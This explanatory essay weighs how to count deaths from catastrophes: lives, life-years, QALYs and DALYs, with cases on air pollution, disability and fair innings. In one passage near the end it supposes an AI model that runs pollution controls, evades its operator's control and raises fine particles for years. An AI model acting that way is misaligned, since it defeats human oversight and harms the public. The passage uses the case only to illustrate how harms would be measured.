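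So the protesters defeated one poorly supported number but didn't settle whether years should count at all. Twenty years later, EPA brought age back in another form. Its 2023 estimates of the damage from greenhouse gases gave each remaining year of life the same value, without discounting. Kniesner and Viscusi calculate that this makes preventing a death worth $24.8 million at birth, $12.6 million at 40 and $2.8 million at 80.

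### What people pay at different ages

Studies of American workers find that the value of a statistical life (VSL) rises with age until midlife and then falls. In the estimates that Kniesner and Viscusi use, it climbs from $6.1 million at age 18 to a peak of $14.3 million at 46, then falls to $9.4 million at 62, where the data end. The value of each remaining year peaks later, at 54, and is higher at 62 than at 39. If people valued their safety in proportion to the years they had left, the VSL would fall steadily from childhood.

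How much the VSL falls after middle age depends on the method. Aldy and Viscusi earlier estimated that the VSL at age 60 was less than half the level for people in their thirties. The newer estimates, which adjust for differences between generations, show a drop of about a quarter, from $14 million at age 40 to $10.6 million at age 60.

For people past working age, researchers have to rely mostly on surveys. Blomquist and colleagues surveyed adults about treatments that would lower the risk of dying from asthma. The implied VSL stayed between $6 million and $10 million from age 23 to 75, peaking at $9.4 million at 66, then fell to $4.9 million at 85 and $2.3 million at 92. It roughly halved between 66 and 85, while remaining life expectancy falls by about two-thirds over the same ages.

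These results give Harris some support on one point. Older people will pay a good deal to stay alive, and well into their seventies they seem to want this no less than much younger adults do. The results are also evidence that people don't value their own safety at a constant amount per life-year.

We cannot tell from these figures how bad a death is. The figure for an 18-year-old is less than half that for a 46-year-old, but nobody concludes that the 18-year-old's death is less than half as bad. Teenagers have less money, and the figures rise and fall with age much as income usually does. Likewise, a lower or equal figure at 85 would not show whether an 85-year-old's death matters less than a younger person's or just as much.

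Studies of the value of a statistical life (VSL) measure what people would give up to slightly reduce a small risk to themselves. Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, write that the VSL is "emphatically not the value of a human life", though they think it is the best tool for judging regulations.

Surveys about children pose an added difficulty because parents answer for them. In some, parents would pay twice as much to reduce a risk to a child as to reduce the same risk to themselves. In others, they would pay about the same for each, and Kniesner and Viscusi consider the evidence too mixed to justify a premium for children. In one French survey, parents valued a child's safety highly, but valued the safety of other adults in the household almost as much.

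### Guidance in 2025 and 2026

American agencies mostly use one VSL for all ages. Their general instructions are in Circular A-4, issued by the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* explains that OMB rewrote the circular in 2023, then withdrew the rewrite in February 2025 and returned to the 2003 version. Under the 2003 version, which Graham's office issued four months after the Baltimore meeting, agencies may not adjust a VSL for age. They may also present results in life-years, but should then use a larger value per year for older people, which partly offsets the lower value that counting years would otherwise give their deaths.

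The Consumer Product Safety Commission tried to depart from this for children. Its 2024 guidance valued reductions in risk to under-18s at twice the adult figure, or about $26 million per death prevented, for use in testing how sensitive its results were. It withdrew the guidance on February 24, 2026, and went back to a single value for all ages. The notice in the Federal Register (2026) gives several reasons, including that the evidence came from only four surveys and that the value would halve on a person's 18th birthday. The commission also worried that it might give less priority to rules that protect older people.

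EPA has stopped putting a monetary value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone because it considers the estimates too uncertain. Its analysis of these two pollutants therefore assigns no monetary value to preventing a death, whatever the person's age. After criticism, EPA administrator Lee Zeldin said the agency would still consider lives saved (ABC News, 2026). Hubbell and Krupnick object that the analysis still includes companies' costs, which biases it toward weak rules.

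British practice is more mixed. The Treasury's Green Book, the manual for appraising public spending, has long included values per prevented fatality, per life-year and per QALY. Transport officials apply the same value to a road death at any age. Air pollution analysts usually count life-years, because dirty air shortens many lives by varying amounts and is rarely listed as the cause on a death certificate.

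## The case for counting years of life lost

Two independent arguments support counting life-years. The ethical argument is that death is bad for people because of the life it takes from them, so a death that takes more life is worse. The measurement argument is that when a hazard slightly raises death rates across a whole population, researchers can often estimate how many years of life it took but not how many people it killed. Air pollution is the best-studied case.

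### What death takes away

Philosophers call the ethical view the deprivation account. Thomas Nagel defended it in a 1970 essay, and *The badness of death and priorities in health* (Solberg and Gamlund 2016) describes it as the standard view of why death is bad. The account compares the life a person had with the longer life they would otherwise have had. If someone who would have lived to 80 dies at 40, death deprives them of whatever good the next 40 years would have held.

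Epicurus argued that death is nothing to us, because death is absent while we exist and we no longer exist once it comes. The philosopher John Broome, in *The Badness of Death and the Goodness of Life*, accepts that the dead suffer no harm at any time, but denies that this makes death harmless. Cutting the last chapter of a book makes the book shorter without changing the pages that remain. Similarly, a life can be worse for being shorter without being worse at any moment.

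Broome also rejects the opposite idea, on which Harris relies, that everyone who dies loses everything. Comparing someone before and after a loss requires that the person exist at both times. Admiral Nelson lost his right arm at Tenerife because he went on living without it, but he didn't lose his left arm when he was killed at Trafalgar, because he no longer existed to be without it. The valid comparison is between a longer life and a shorter one. The difference is only the rest of the person's life, which is finite and larger for some people than for others.

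Losing "everything" could also mean losing 100% of the life one had left, whether that was 50 years or five. Health economists have a measure of this kind, called proportional shortfall. In an example from *Severity and death* (Ehlert 2024), people can expect to live to 80. A 40-year-old who will die at 50 loses 75% of their remaining life, as does a 70-year-old who will die at 72 and a half. If everyone in a group dies at once, each loses 100%, and adding up the shares gives the death count. Ehlert finds no theory of the badness of death that supports measuring losses this way. The deprivation account supports the rival measure, absolute shortfall, which counts 30 years lost for the younger person and seven and a half for the older.

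Strictly, the deprivation account concerns the good things in a life, not its length. Using it to count years requires a view of how the good of separate years combines. The simplest option Broome considers is to add up the good of each year, so that if all years are equally good, the badness of a death is proportional to the number of years lost. Another option judges a life by its average year. This implies that if every year is equally good, dying at 40 is no worse than dying at 80, which is hard to believe. Other theories give extra weight to a life that improves, or to how it ends. Broome doesn't choose among these theories in this essay, and doubts that every pair of lives has a definite ranking. Counting life-years therefore assumes simple addition and equally good years, and someone could accept the deprivation account without accepting either assumption.

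### Adding years across people

Even if a death at 25 is worse for the victim than a death at 85, adding up the losses from a whole event requires assuming that a year is worth as much to one person as to another, that what is bad for a person is also bad overall, and that it doesn't matter how the lost years are spread among people. Broome accepts that what is bad for a person is bad overall, but says that fairness in how goods are distributed also matters to public decisions.

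The assumption about spread is the easiest to doubt. A 30-year-old American who dies loses about 50 years of life, or roughly 440,000 hours. If harm is measured by adding up the hours lost, an event that shortened 440,000 lives by one hour each would be as bad as that death. Hardly anyone would agree, because none of those 440,000 people would lose a career, a marriage or the chance to see their children grow up.

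A defender of adding can show that ignoring losses because they are small goes badly wrong when there are enough of them. Suppose each of a town's 440,000 residents, one after another, is about to die 50 years early, and the town can prevent each death by taking one hour from the end of everybody's life. Each rescue looks plainly right on its own, but after 440,000 rescues every resident has given up about 50 years and is no better off than if nobody had been rescued.

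Governments face such choices repeatedly, in rules about traffic, food and smoke. *The Mortality Effects of Long-Term Exposure to Particulate Air Pollution* (2010), by the UK's Committee on the Medical Effects of Air Pollutants, estimates that reducing fine particles by one microgram per cubic meter across the country would lengthen the lives of people born in 2008 by about 20 days on average. Over 106 years, the reduction would save some 4 million life-years, as many as preventing 80,000 deaths that each took 50 years of life. Adding up small gains makes sense for a policy like this because the same people gain and lose from many such decisions.

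A catastrophe is different because it may happen only once, so the people who lose most have no later chance to gain. Someone could, without contradiction, add up small losses when setting air-quality standards and still think 80,000 early deaths in one week are far worse than everyone losing 20 days of life.

### Infants

If death is bad because it takes away future life, the worst time to die is right after birth. On the 2024 US life table, a newborn who dies loses 79.0 years, a 15-year-old 64.6 and a 25-year-old 55.0. But Solberg and Gamlund quote the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who thought most people consider the death of a three-year-old worse than an infant's, and an adolescent's worse still. They also quote health ethicists who find deaths in childhood especially tragic because children lose the most years.

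Jeff McMahan, in *The Ethics of Killing* (2002), accounts for Dworkin's ranking with what he calls time-relative interests. In Ehlert's notation, the badness of a death depends on

w × r

where w is the well-being the person loses and r is the strength of the psychological ties between the person now and the same person later. Millum (2015), in *Age and Death*, explains that these ties depend on how much of a person's mental life carries over, how rich it is, and how far earlier and later thoughts refer to one another. A newborn has no plans and doesn't know that it has a future. In McMahan's words, the future it loses "might just as well have belonged to someone else".

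Suppose, for illustration, that r is 1 for a 15-year-old. A newborn's death then counts for less than the 15-year-old's if the newborn's r is below 0.82, and for about as much as a death at 65 if the newborn's r is 0.25.

In one of McMahan's cases, a 35-year-old woman is due to give birth tomorrow, and because of complications doctors can save either her or the fetus, but not both. Whichever they save will live another 35 years. Counting life-years therefore gives no reason to prefer either, but McMahan expects most of us to think the doctors should save the woman, for her own sake as well as her family's.

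McMahan also appeals to how societies treat miscarriage. Millum cites American figures for 2008, when there were 1,118,000 miscarriages and stillbirths and 2,471,984 deaths after birth. If each miscarriage or stillbirth took 79 years of life, the total would be about 88 million life-years. Deaths after birth would match that only if they had taken an average of 36 years each, and most Americans die far too old to lose that many. If people believed that a miscarriage was the worst kind of death, they would presumably spend far more on preventing it.

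The philosopher Ben Bradley suggests that the harm of death to a fetus may be enormous but matter less morally, because a fetus has lower moral status. Millum doubts this, since people usually reason from the size of a harm to how much it matters. The two explanations have nearly the same effect on setting priorities, though, because both give less weight to the earliest deaths.

Broome objects instead that McMahan's view gives incoherent advice. Suppose a newborn and a young adult each have a disease that will kill them in 30 years unless a doctor treats it now, and the doctor can treat only one. Today the adult has stronger ties to the future, so the doctor should treat the adult. But in 30 years, the younger patient will have more to lose, so the doctor would wish to have chosen differently. Millum replies that we should judge the ties at the time of death, not at the time of treatment.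 The doctor should then treat the newborn, and the incoherence disappears.

Whether health agencies should use McMahan's discount is unsettled. Solberg and Gamlund suggest it as an alternative to the discounting and age weights that the Global Burden of Disease studies once used. Ehlert argues that McMahan's discount is hard to use in health care for now because it fits no existing account of how severe an illness is.

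The dispute may matter little for events that kill people of all ages. Millum thinks that a normal five-year-old already has most of what makes a person's future important to them, including lasting memories, friendships and perhaps a fear of death. If he is right, the discount would apply only to deaths in the first few years of life. A life-year count could include it by giving those deaths less weight, which would barely change the total for an event that killed mostly adults.

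### Short lives in poor countries

Suppose a virus kills 1,000 people aged 20 in each of two countries. People of that age can expect to live another 65 years in the richer country and another 45 in the poorer one. By national life tables, the richer country loses 65,000 life-years and the poorer one loses 45,000. A catastrophe threshold of 50,000 life-years would count only the first outbreak, although both killed the same number of people at the same age. The deaths in the poorer country would count as a smaller loss because bad housing and weak hospitals had already shortened lives there.

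The usual reply is to use one reference table for everyone, as the Global Burden of Disease studies do. With a shared table, the two outbreaks cause the same loss of life-years. Researchers can do this within a country too. *The cost of child health inequalities in Aotearoa New Zealand* compared the ages at which Māori children died with the life expectancy of non-Māori children of the same sex, so that lower Māori life expectancy did not reduce the estimated loss.

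The shared table removes the inequality, but it fits less well with the deprivation account. If a 20-year-old in the poorer country would have lived another 45 years, the virus took 45 years, not 65. Poverty caused the loss of the other 20. A defender of the table can say that a law shouldn't use one injustice to discount another, and that seems right. But this is an argument from equality, close to the one Harris makes for the cancer patient whom rescuers pass over. Anyone who accepts it for nationality has to explain why age is different. The best available answer is the one defenders of life-years give when critics compare age with race, which is that people pass through every age, but hardly anyone swaps a short national life expectancy for a long one.

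### When nobody can count the deaths

The argument from measurement doesn't depend on any view about why death is bad. Suppose four people would have died at 70, 71, 72 and 73, but all four are exposed to a hazard and the deaths occur at 69, 70, 71 and 72. Each person may have died a year early, or the hazard may have killed only the person who would have lived to 73, who died at 69, while the others died when they would have anyway. The recorded ages are the same in both cases.

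Suppose four people are exposed to a hazard, and their ages at death add up to 282 instead of the 286 they would have reached without it. A researcher could compare them with a similar group that escaped the hazard, but this wouldn't show which exposed person matched which unexposed one. The comparison would therefore show a loss of four life-years, but not whether the hazard brought forward one death, four deaths or some number in between.

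*Premature Deaths, Statistical Lives, and Years of Life Lost* (Hammitt, Morfeld and Tuomisto, 2020) describes what statisticians call an identification problem for environmental hazards in general. Even perfect mortality data would not show whether everyone exposed dies a little earlier than they otherwise would, or a small fraction die much earlier while the rest are unaffected.

Researchers nevertheless publish numbers of "attributable" deaths. They usually divide the death rate among exposed people by the rate among unexposed people to get a relative risk, R, and then attribute a fraction (R − 1) / R of the deaths to the hazard. This is the same as subtracting the deaths they would expect at the unexposed rate. Here is the calculation for the four people:

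| Age | Exposed people alive | Deaths | Deaths expected at unexposed rate | Attributable deaths | Average years left without the hazard | Life-years lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 69 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 70 | 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| 71 | 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 72 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| **Total** | | **4** | **1.92** | **2.08** | | **4.0** |

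The formula gives about two attributable deaths, which is wrong whether the hazard killed one person or shortened all four lives. But the life-years lost come to exactly four. Morfeld (2004) proves in *Years of Life Lost due to exposure* that this total is right if the exposed and unexposed groups are truly comparable and the exposure never lengthens anyone's life. The proof uses imaginary pairs of identical twins, only one of whom is exposed.

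The second condition matters because one person's gain can offset other people's losses in the total. Suppose the hazard let the person due to die at 70 live to 72, and shortened each of the others' lives by two years. The deaths would again occur at 69, 70, 71 and 72, so the calculation would again give a net loss of four years, even though three people had lost six years between them.

Morfeld also shows that only the total is reliable. The table assigns 2.5 lost years to the death at 69, but that person lost either one year or four, depending on which story is true. The figure for years lost to a single cause of death, such as lung cancer, is unreliable for the same reason. Giving more weight to younger victims from these data therefore requires guessing how many years each person lost. Nor can anyone calculate life-years lost per death, because that requires the number of deaths.

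### The air pollution dispute

COMEAP faced this problem when it estimated the harm from human-made fine particles in the UK in 2008. The committee put the effect at nearly 29,000 deaths and 340,000 life-years. But it did not believe that pollution had killed 29,000 people who were otherwise unaffected by it, because dirty air acts together with heart disease and other causes. It gave three ways in which the same 340,000 years might be spread:

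| Deaths that pollution brought forward | Average loss per death |
|---|---|
| 29,000, with pollution as the only cause | 11½ years |
| 200,000, with pollution as one cause among several | about 2 years |
| all deaths in the UK that year | about 6 months |

COMEAP considered the top and bottom rows extremely unlikely and the middle one more reasonable, though still speculative. It recommended describing the result as "an effect equivalent to a specific number of deaths at typical ages" and always reporting the life-years lost alongside it.

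This also affects the objection about tiny losses, because we can't tell from mortality data whether air pollution shortens many lives a little or fewer lives a lot. People who think it matters morally how losses are distributed therefore can't apply their view here.

COMEAP had a further reason for preferring life-years when judging policies. Cleaner air reduces deaths in the first few years, but the people it saves die later, so deaths in some later years are higher than they would have been. The total number of deaths among people alive when the policy starts doesn't change. The lasting benefit is that people live longer. COMEAP estimated that removing all human-made fine particles would save 36.5 million life-years over 106 years, partly because the population would become larger and older. Harris's claim that saving lives adds nothing to the world's total life-years holds only if the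 population stays the same size.

The estimates were uncertain whether expressed in deaths or life-years. The committee thought the true figures could be from one-sixth to double its estimates, because the effect of particles on death rates was uncertain. For England and Wales, that meant 4,700 to 51,000 deaths, or 55,000 to 597,000 life-years. It also conceded that people find totals in the millions hard to interpret. COMEAP's *Particulate air pollution* later updated the advice on making these estimates, and a newer statement replaced it in March 2022.

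Morfeld and a colleague, Thomas Erren, had a longer argument about the same point with the WHO's European project on the health risks of air pollution. They complained that its method could not give the number of premature deaths. Héroux, Brunekreef and colleagues (2016) replied for the project in *Response to “Quantifying the health impacts of ambient air pollutants”*. They argued that everyone dies eventually, so pollution can only bring deaths forward. All the deaths it causes are therefore premature, and they argued that the usual formula counts them correctly.

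The first half of that reply is right, but the second doesn't follow. All four people in the example die, and the hazard can only make them die sooner, yet the formula gives 2.08 deaths when the answer may be one or four. Héroux, Anderson and colleagues agreed in a second reply, *Response to: Premature deaths attributed to ambient air pollutants* (2017), that the formula can give too many deaths or too few. They called the death figure "reasonable albeit ambiguous" and said years of life lost were preferable.

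Assessments have continued to differ in whether they count deaths, life-years lost or both. *Choices Behind Numbers*, a review of European assessments, lists several that reported only deaths. Clean Air for Europe, an assessment for the European Commission, reported an average loss of 8.1 months of life. It also calculated deaths, because its analysts found it hard to put a money value on a life-year at different ages. *Premature mortality and years of life lost attributable to ambient air pollution* gives both deaths and life-years lost for Israel.

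Death figures remain useful for some purposes. According to Hammitt and colleagues, economists can value a reduction in pollution without knowing how many deaths it would postpone, because they value changes in risk rather than the rescue of particular people. But better information about who faces the risk could change that value.

### Where investigators can count the dead

None of this applies to an explosion, where rescuers can find the bodies and investigators can establish who died and why. In a confirmed outbreak, laboratory tests can link most victims to the pathogen. In both cases, the death count is more certain than the number of life-years lost, which has to be estimated because nobody knows how long each victim would have lived, particularly if some were already ill. The argument from measurement is therefore weakest for the sudden attacks that the AI catastrophe laws mostly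 describe, and the case for counting years in those attacks has to rest on ethics.

Counting life-years could apply to slower harm. Suppose an AI model that manages pollution controls at a group of power stations evades its operator's control and raises fine-particle levels for years. Epidemiologists could estimate the life-years lost but couldn't list the victims, so a court deciding whether more than 50 people had died would have no exact count.

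The court might still be able to answer. If the hazard caused the rise in death rates, it brought forward at least about 37% as many deaths as the formula gives. If an estimate of 140 attributable deaths was accurate, the pollution would therefore have shortened more than 50 lives. The court couldn't tell whether those people had lost a month each or 20 years.

Other scattered AI harms fit the air pollution model less well. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, investigators may be able to read the conversations and study each death separately, so they wouldn't need to infer the number of deaths from death rates. Death rates could also be misleading, because a chatbot that gives bad advice to some patients may send others to a doctor in time. That would break Morfeld's condition that the exposure never lengthens a life. Population data would then show only the net effect, and could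 show no loss even if the bad advice had killed hundreds of people.

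## Healthy life-years and the objection from disability

Suppose someone dies at 60 who could have expected another 20 years at a health score of 0.7, where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as being dead. The loss is 20 life-years but only 14 QALYs (20 × 0.7). If another 60-year-old dies who could have expected 20 years in full health, the loss is 20 in either unit.

Hardly anyone is in full health at every age, so adjusting for health reduces the loss counted for almost every death. Turner and colleagues recommend measuring losses against the average health of similar people, which declines with age. The adjustment therefore usually removes a larger share of the life-years counted when old people die, which gives the deaths of young people slightly more relative weight than plain life-years do.

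### What a DALY counts at death

In DALYs, the same death at 60 counts as 20 years lost rather than 14, because a DALY total scales down only the years lived with an illness. *The impact of a healthy lifestyle on Disability-Adjusted Life Years* gives the example of a person who lives for 5 years with diabetes, at a disability weight of 0.20, and dies 30 years early. The total is 1 year for the diabetes plus 30 for the death, although the person would presumably have had diabetes for those 30 years too.

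The Global Burden of Disease studies still work this way. They use a standard life expectancy at each age, without adjusting for the victims' earlier health or for any illness that had already reduced their life expectancy. *Disability-adjusted life years associated with chronic comorbidities*, a study from British Columbia, used the same standard life-expectancy table for people with and without HIV.

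DALYs do discount a disabled person's future when analysts use them to compare treatments. If doctors had saved the 60-year-old, 20 more years at a disability weight of 0.3 would have added 6 DALYs, so the rescue would have reduced the total by at most 14.

The reduction can be smaller still, because the person eventually dies and the method counts some lost years for that later death. Airoldi (2007), in *Gains in QALYs vs DALYs averted*, considers a woman with a health score of 0.8 who dies at 35. Her death counts as 45 lost years on an English life table. A treatment that gave her 30 more years at 0.5 would gain 15 QALYs but avert only 12 DALYs. In another example, giving a dying 65-year-old one more year at 0.1 increases the burden of disease by 0.16 DALYs, as if the extra year were worse than death.

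So a DALY count after a disaster gives disabled victims the same weight as anyone else of their age, but a DALY-based decision about whom to rescue does not.

### Double jeopardy

In *QALYfying the value of life*, Harris (1987) accepts QALYs as a way to choose between treatments for one patient. Most people would rather have one healthy year than three in severe discomfort. But it doesn't follow that someone facing three uncomfortable years should die so that a stranger can have one healthy year.

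Harris's "double jeopardy" objection is that allocating treatment by QALYs penalizes people for misfortunes they have already had. Someone left in poor health by an accident gains fewer QALYs from being kept alive, and so has a weaker claim to life-saving treatment.

Harris imagines choosing between an accident victim who would survive with paraplegia and a patient who would have about five years in perfect health. Counting healthy life-years would favor the second patient only if paraplegia had a very low score. At 0.55, a figure from one survey, ten years with paraplegia count as 5.5 healthy years.

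*How to Allocate Scarce Health Resources Without Discriminating Against People with Disabilities* (John, Millum and Wasserman, 2016) gives a cleaner case. Valentina and Deepak both need a liver transplant, and either would live another 20 years with one. Valentina is otherwise healthy and would gain 20 QALYs. Deepak has paraplegia and would gain 11, so a hospital that maximizes QALYs would always choose Valentina.

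Alan Williams, the economist who did much to promote the QALY, replied in the same journal issue that a given improvement in health should count equally whoever gets it. This is equal treatment of improvements rather than of patients, and Deepak loses because the improvement on offer to him is smaller.

### Choosing behind a veil

Singer, McKie and colleagues (1995), in *Double jeopardy and the use of QALYs in health care allocation*, tried to identify what was sound in the objection and then answer it. Lecture notes from Pomona College, *QALYs and the original position*, set out their argument. Singer and colleagues first pointed out that QALYs often favor people in poor health when a treatment improves health without extending life. Curing someone whose health is rated 0.55 gains up to 0.45 QALYs a year, compared with at most 0.2 for someone rated 0.8.

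They conceded that disabled people can lose when the treatment saves lives. To test whether this is unfair, they used the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose rules without knowing who they will turn out to be. They argued that self-interested people behind the veil would want doctors to save whoever had the most to gain from living.

The Pomona College notes suggest a calculation that clarifies the argument. Suppose you have an equal chance of being Valentina or Deepak. If the hospital always saves Valentina, you get 10 QALYs on average (half of 20). If it tosses a coin, you have a one-in-four chance of 20 QALYs and a one-in-four chance of 11, or 7.75 on average. Your chance of surviving is 50% either way.

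Harris objected that a coin toss leaves everyone eligible to be saved, while the QALY rule makes only half eligible. McKie, Kuhse and colleagues answered in *Another peep behind the veil* that eligibility is no advantage behind the veil of ignorance if the chance of survival is 50% under either rule. They are right about what a self-interested person would choose, though a coin toss might still be fairer.

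Harris also noted that Rawls's choosers would pick the rule with the best worst outcome, not the best average. John and colleagues show why this matters by looking at whole lives. Suppose both patients are 40, one has had paraplegia since birth, and whoever gets the treatment lives to 80:

| Patient saved | Lifetime QALYs, person with paraplegia | Lifetime QALYs, healthy person | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
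| Healthy person | 22 | 80 | 51 |
| Person with paraplegia | 44 | 40 | 42 |

Someone who wanted the best average would save the healthy person, while someone who wanted to avoid the worst outcome would save the person with paraplegia, since 40 is better than 22. Neither would toss a coin, so Rawls's rule doesn't support Harris's equal chances either. John and colleagues favor giving moderate extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off.

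The underlying disagreement is about how much each patient has at stake. Harris holds that everyone who wants to live has an equal interest in living, while Singer and colleagues think this interest is greater when the life ahead is better. If Singer and colleagues are right, the calculation for Valentina and Deepak makes sense, but if Harris is right, the two patients have the same amount at stake and the figures of 20 and 11 are irrelevant. Choosing behind the veil can't settle this, because people there would need to know the answer before they could choose.

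The deprivation account of death supports Singer and colleagues, since someone with a worse future loses less by dying. But this helps their case only if the health score measures how good a life is, which is doubtful. Scores usually reflect the general public's preferences, and Turner and colleagues cite Daniel Kahneman's point that people with paraplegia often adapt in ways outsiders don't expect. Someone can therefore accept that better futures are worth more and still doubt that Deepak's 20 years are worth only 11 of Valentina's.

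### From rationing to measuring

Much of this argument may seem irrelevant to a catastrophe threshold, which isn't used to decide who gets a liver. Schroeder, in *Value choices in summary measures of population health*, compares health measures with the floor area of an apartment. Measuring an apartment in square feet doesn't commit anyone to valuing a square foot of closet as much as a square foot of kitchen, but choosing an apartment by floor area alone does.

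A threshold is a choice of that second kind. Suppose a law defined a catastrophe as a loss of more than 1,000 QALYs. An attack that killed 60 people like the 60-year-old with a score of 0.7 would take 840 QALYs and fall below the threshold. An attack that killed 60 people of the same age in full health would take 1,200 and exceed it. Both attacks would take 1,200 life-years, but the first would not count as a catastrophe because its victims were already ill or disabled.

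This is double jeopardy without any scarce treatment to justify it, which seems a good reason not to use QALYs for the fatal part of a threshold. A DALY count avoids the problem because it gives 1,200 years for the deaths in each attack. Harris would still object that both units count years instead of people. He wrote in 1987 that "a disaster is the greater the more victims there are".

### Limits in American law

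American law has largely accepted the disability objection. Oregon tried to use QALYs to rank the treatments that Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, would pay for. *Bubbles under the wallpaper* (Beckstead and Ord, 2013) reports that the objection became nationally prominent after these attempts were overturned on antidiscrimination grounds.

Congress has since limited the use of QALYs in two statutes. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 bars Medicare, the public insurance program for older and disabled people, from using a cost-per-QALY threshold to decide what to cover or how much to pay. The same ban covers similar measures that discount a life because of disability. The act also bars the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute, a research funder it created, from using such a threshold to judge whether care is cost-effective.

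The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 lets Medicare negotiate some drug prices but forbids it from using research in those negotiations in a way that puts a lower value on extending the lives of elderly, disabled or terminally ill people. Because this wording covers age as well as disability, it could also rule out some uses of plain life-years.

In May 2024, the Department of Health and Human Services went further with a rule under Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act. The rule bars organizations that receive the department's money, including state Medicaid programs and most hospitals, from denying or limiting care based on a measure that values added life less because of disability. A bill to ban QALYs across federal health programs passed the House that year but did not become law in that Congress.

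Only Congress can change the two statutes, but the department can rewrite its own rule, so anyone relying on the rule in 2026 should check the current text. All these limits concern health care, so they probably wouldn't stop a legislature from defining an AI catastrophe in QALYs, though disability groups would have good reason to oppose that definition.

### Giving every added year the same value

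Some analysts have responded with measures that value every added year of life equally. The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, an American organization that assesses whether drugs are worth their prices, reports "equal value of life years gained" alongside QALYs.

*A principled approach to non-discrimination in cost-effectiveness* illustrates the difference with a treatment that raises the chance of surviving into a second period from 10% to 100%. People without a prior disability would spend that period at a score of 0.8, and people with one at 0.4. The treatment gains 0.72 QALYs for the first group and 0.36 for the second. With equal-value life-years, the gain is 0.9 for both groups.

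But this creates what John and colleagues call the "QALY trap". If a year with paraplegia is worth as much as a year without it, curing paraplegia adds no value. Analysts can count better health in years the patient would have lived anyway, but a drug that saves a life and cures a disability would still score no higher for the added years than one that only saves the life.

Beckstead and Ord's case of two 20-year-olds, Alice and Beth, shows another difficulty. Both will soon die of the same disease without treatment, and doctors can treat only one. Alice could have 45 years of life, but would be blind. Beth could have either 60 years blind or 35 in full health, and strongly prefers the 35. If every year counts equally, the best choice is to give Beth the 60 years blind, against her preference. If the doctors respect her preference, she would gain only 35 years, so Alice gets the treatment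 instead.

Beckstead and Ord conclude that giving less weight to years lived with a disability is the least bad solution. John and colleagues disagree, arguing that there can be good reasons to give a smaller benefit to someone who is worse off, and that Beth may have no right to the option she prefers.

A catastrophe threshold can avoid most of this because it has no treatments to rank. It can count every year lost to death in full and still count injuries, as the DALY does, though this double-counts some years. Suppose one incident paralyzes a person who has 40 years left, and a second incident kills that person the next day. If each year of paralysis counts as 0.45 of a year lost, the first incident adds 18 years and the second adds 40. The total is 58 years, though the person had only 40 left. The double counting matters little if the law judges each incident separately.

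### Survivors with lasting injuries

If the second incident never happens, the person lives 40 years with paraplegia. Counts of deaths and of life-years lost would both show no harm. At a score of 0.55, the loss is 18 QALYs, a little less than the 19.7 life-years lost when an average 65-year-old American dies. An attack that paralyzed 51 such people and killed nobody would cause the loss of 918 years of healthy life, about as much as 47 deaths at 65. Under the state AI laws, it would count the same as 51 deaths.

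The loss also depends on how long the injury lasts. Someone whose score drops by 0.3 for ten weeks because of a broken leg loses about 0.06 QALYs, so about 300 such injuries would equal one case of paralysis.

If a count combines injuries and deaths, enough small harms can outweigh a death. Harris quotes a BBC estimate that £200,000 would buy 10 quality-adjusted life-years through kidney dialysis, which keeps people alive, or 266 through hip replacements. Many people would still put dialysis first. A law could reflect that view by counting only serious, lasting injuries, or by keeping a separate threshold for deaths.

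DALY weights now measure only loss of health. Turner and colleagues report criticism that this gives too little weight to permanent disabilities such as blindness, which can change a person's life without making them ill. QALY scores can capture more of a disability's effect on daily life. A law could therefore use QALY scores for survivors' injuries and still count every year lost to death in full.

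## Fair innings and extra weight for early deaths

Death counts and life-years both ignore how long a victim had already lived. Suppose a 20-year-old and a 75-year-old need the same drug, a hospital has only one dose, and either patient would live ten more years with it. Counting lives and counting life-years both give a tie. Many people would still give the dose to the 20-year-old, who has had 55 fewer years of life.

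Their reason is usually called "fair innings", after a turn to bat in cricket. Alan Williams, the economist who answered Harris on QALYs, took it up ten years later in *Intergenerational Equity* (1997). He describes a feeling that everyone is entitled to a normal span of health, perhaps the biblical three score years and ten. On this view, people who die sooner have been cheated and people who live longer are on borrowed time.

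Life-years measure how much life a person lost by dying, while fair innings considers how much they had already lived. Both usually favor the young, who have typically lived few years and have many left. The two differ in the single-dose example because the future gains are equal.

### Versions of the argument

In 1985 Harris, who named the argument, used a fair innings as the cut-off in the tie-breaker but did not fix the age. Someone who dies at 40 has missed a fair innings just as much as someone who dies at 20, so Harris would toss a coin to choose between them.

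The philosopher Michael Lockwood dropped the cut-off and favored whichever patient is younger. *QALYs and ageism* (Tsuchiya, 2000) compares six such proposals and reports Harris's objection to Lockwood's, that it seems invidious to let people die for being slightly older. But a cut-off has the same fault for patients close to it, since a cut-off of 70 favors a patient of 69 over one of 71.

Williams changed the argument by counting QALYs over a whole lifetime instead of years, and by replacing the cut-off with a weight that changes gradually. The weight depends on how far a person's lifetime total would fall short of a fair innings if they weren't treated, and on how much total health people would give up to make lifetimes more equal.

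Suppose everyone is in full health, a fair innings is 70 years, and each patient's weight is 70 divided by the age at which they would die untreated. The weight is then 3.5 for the 20-year-old and 0.93 for the 75-year-old. Ten more years count as 35 for the 20-year-old and 9.3 for the 75-year-old, who would have to gain more than 37 years to reach 35.

Two American philosophers, Daniel Callahan and Norman Daniels, arrive at a cut-off without relying on fairness between patients. Callahan thinks medicine will always find another expensive way to postpone death, so a society has to set an age limit, perhaps between the late seventies and early eighties. Daniels asks how prudent people would spread a fixed share of health care over their own lives. He thinks they would use it to reach a normal lifespan before using any to live beyond it. Both would still relieve pain and disability at any age.

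*Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions* (Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel, 2009) proposes a "complete lives system" for allocating scarce organs, vaccines and other treatments. People aged roughly 15 to 40 get the best chance of treatment, and the youngest and oldest get lower chances. Adolescents come before infants because they have received years of care and schooling that an early death would waste, and because they have plans that take a whole life to carry out. Priority also depends on how long patients would live after treatment and how many people a choice would save. The system allows lotteries between patients with roughly equal claims and, in a public health emergency, priority for people whose work saves others.

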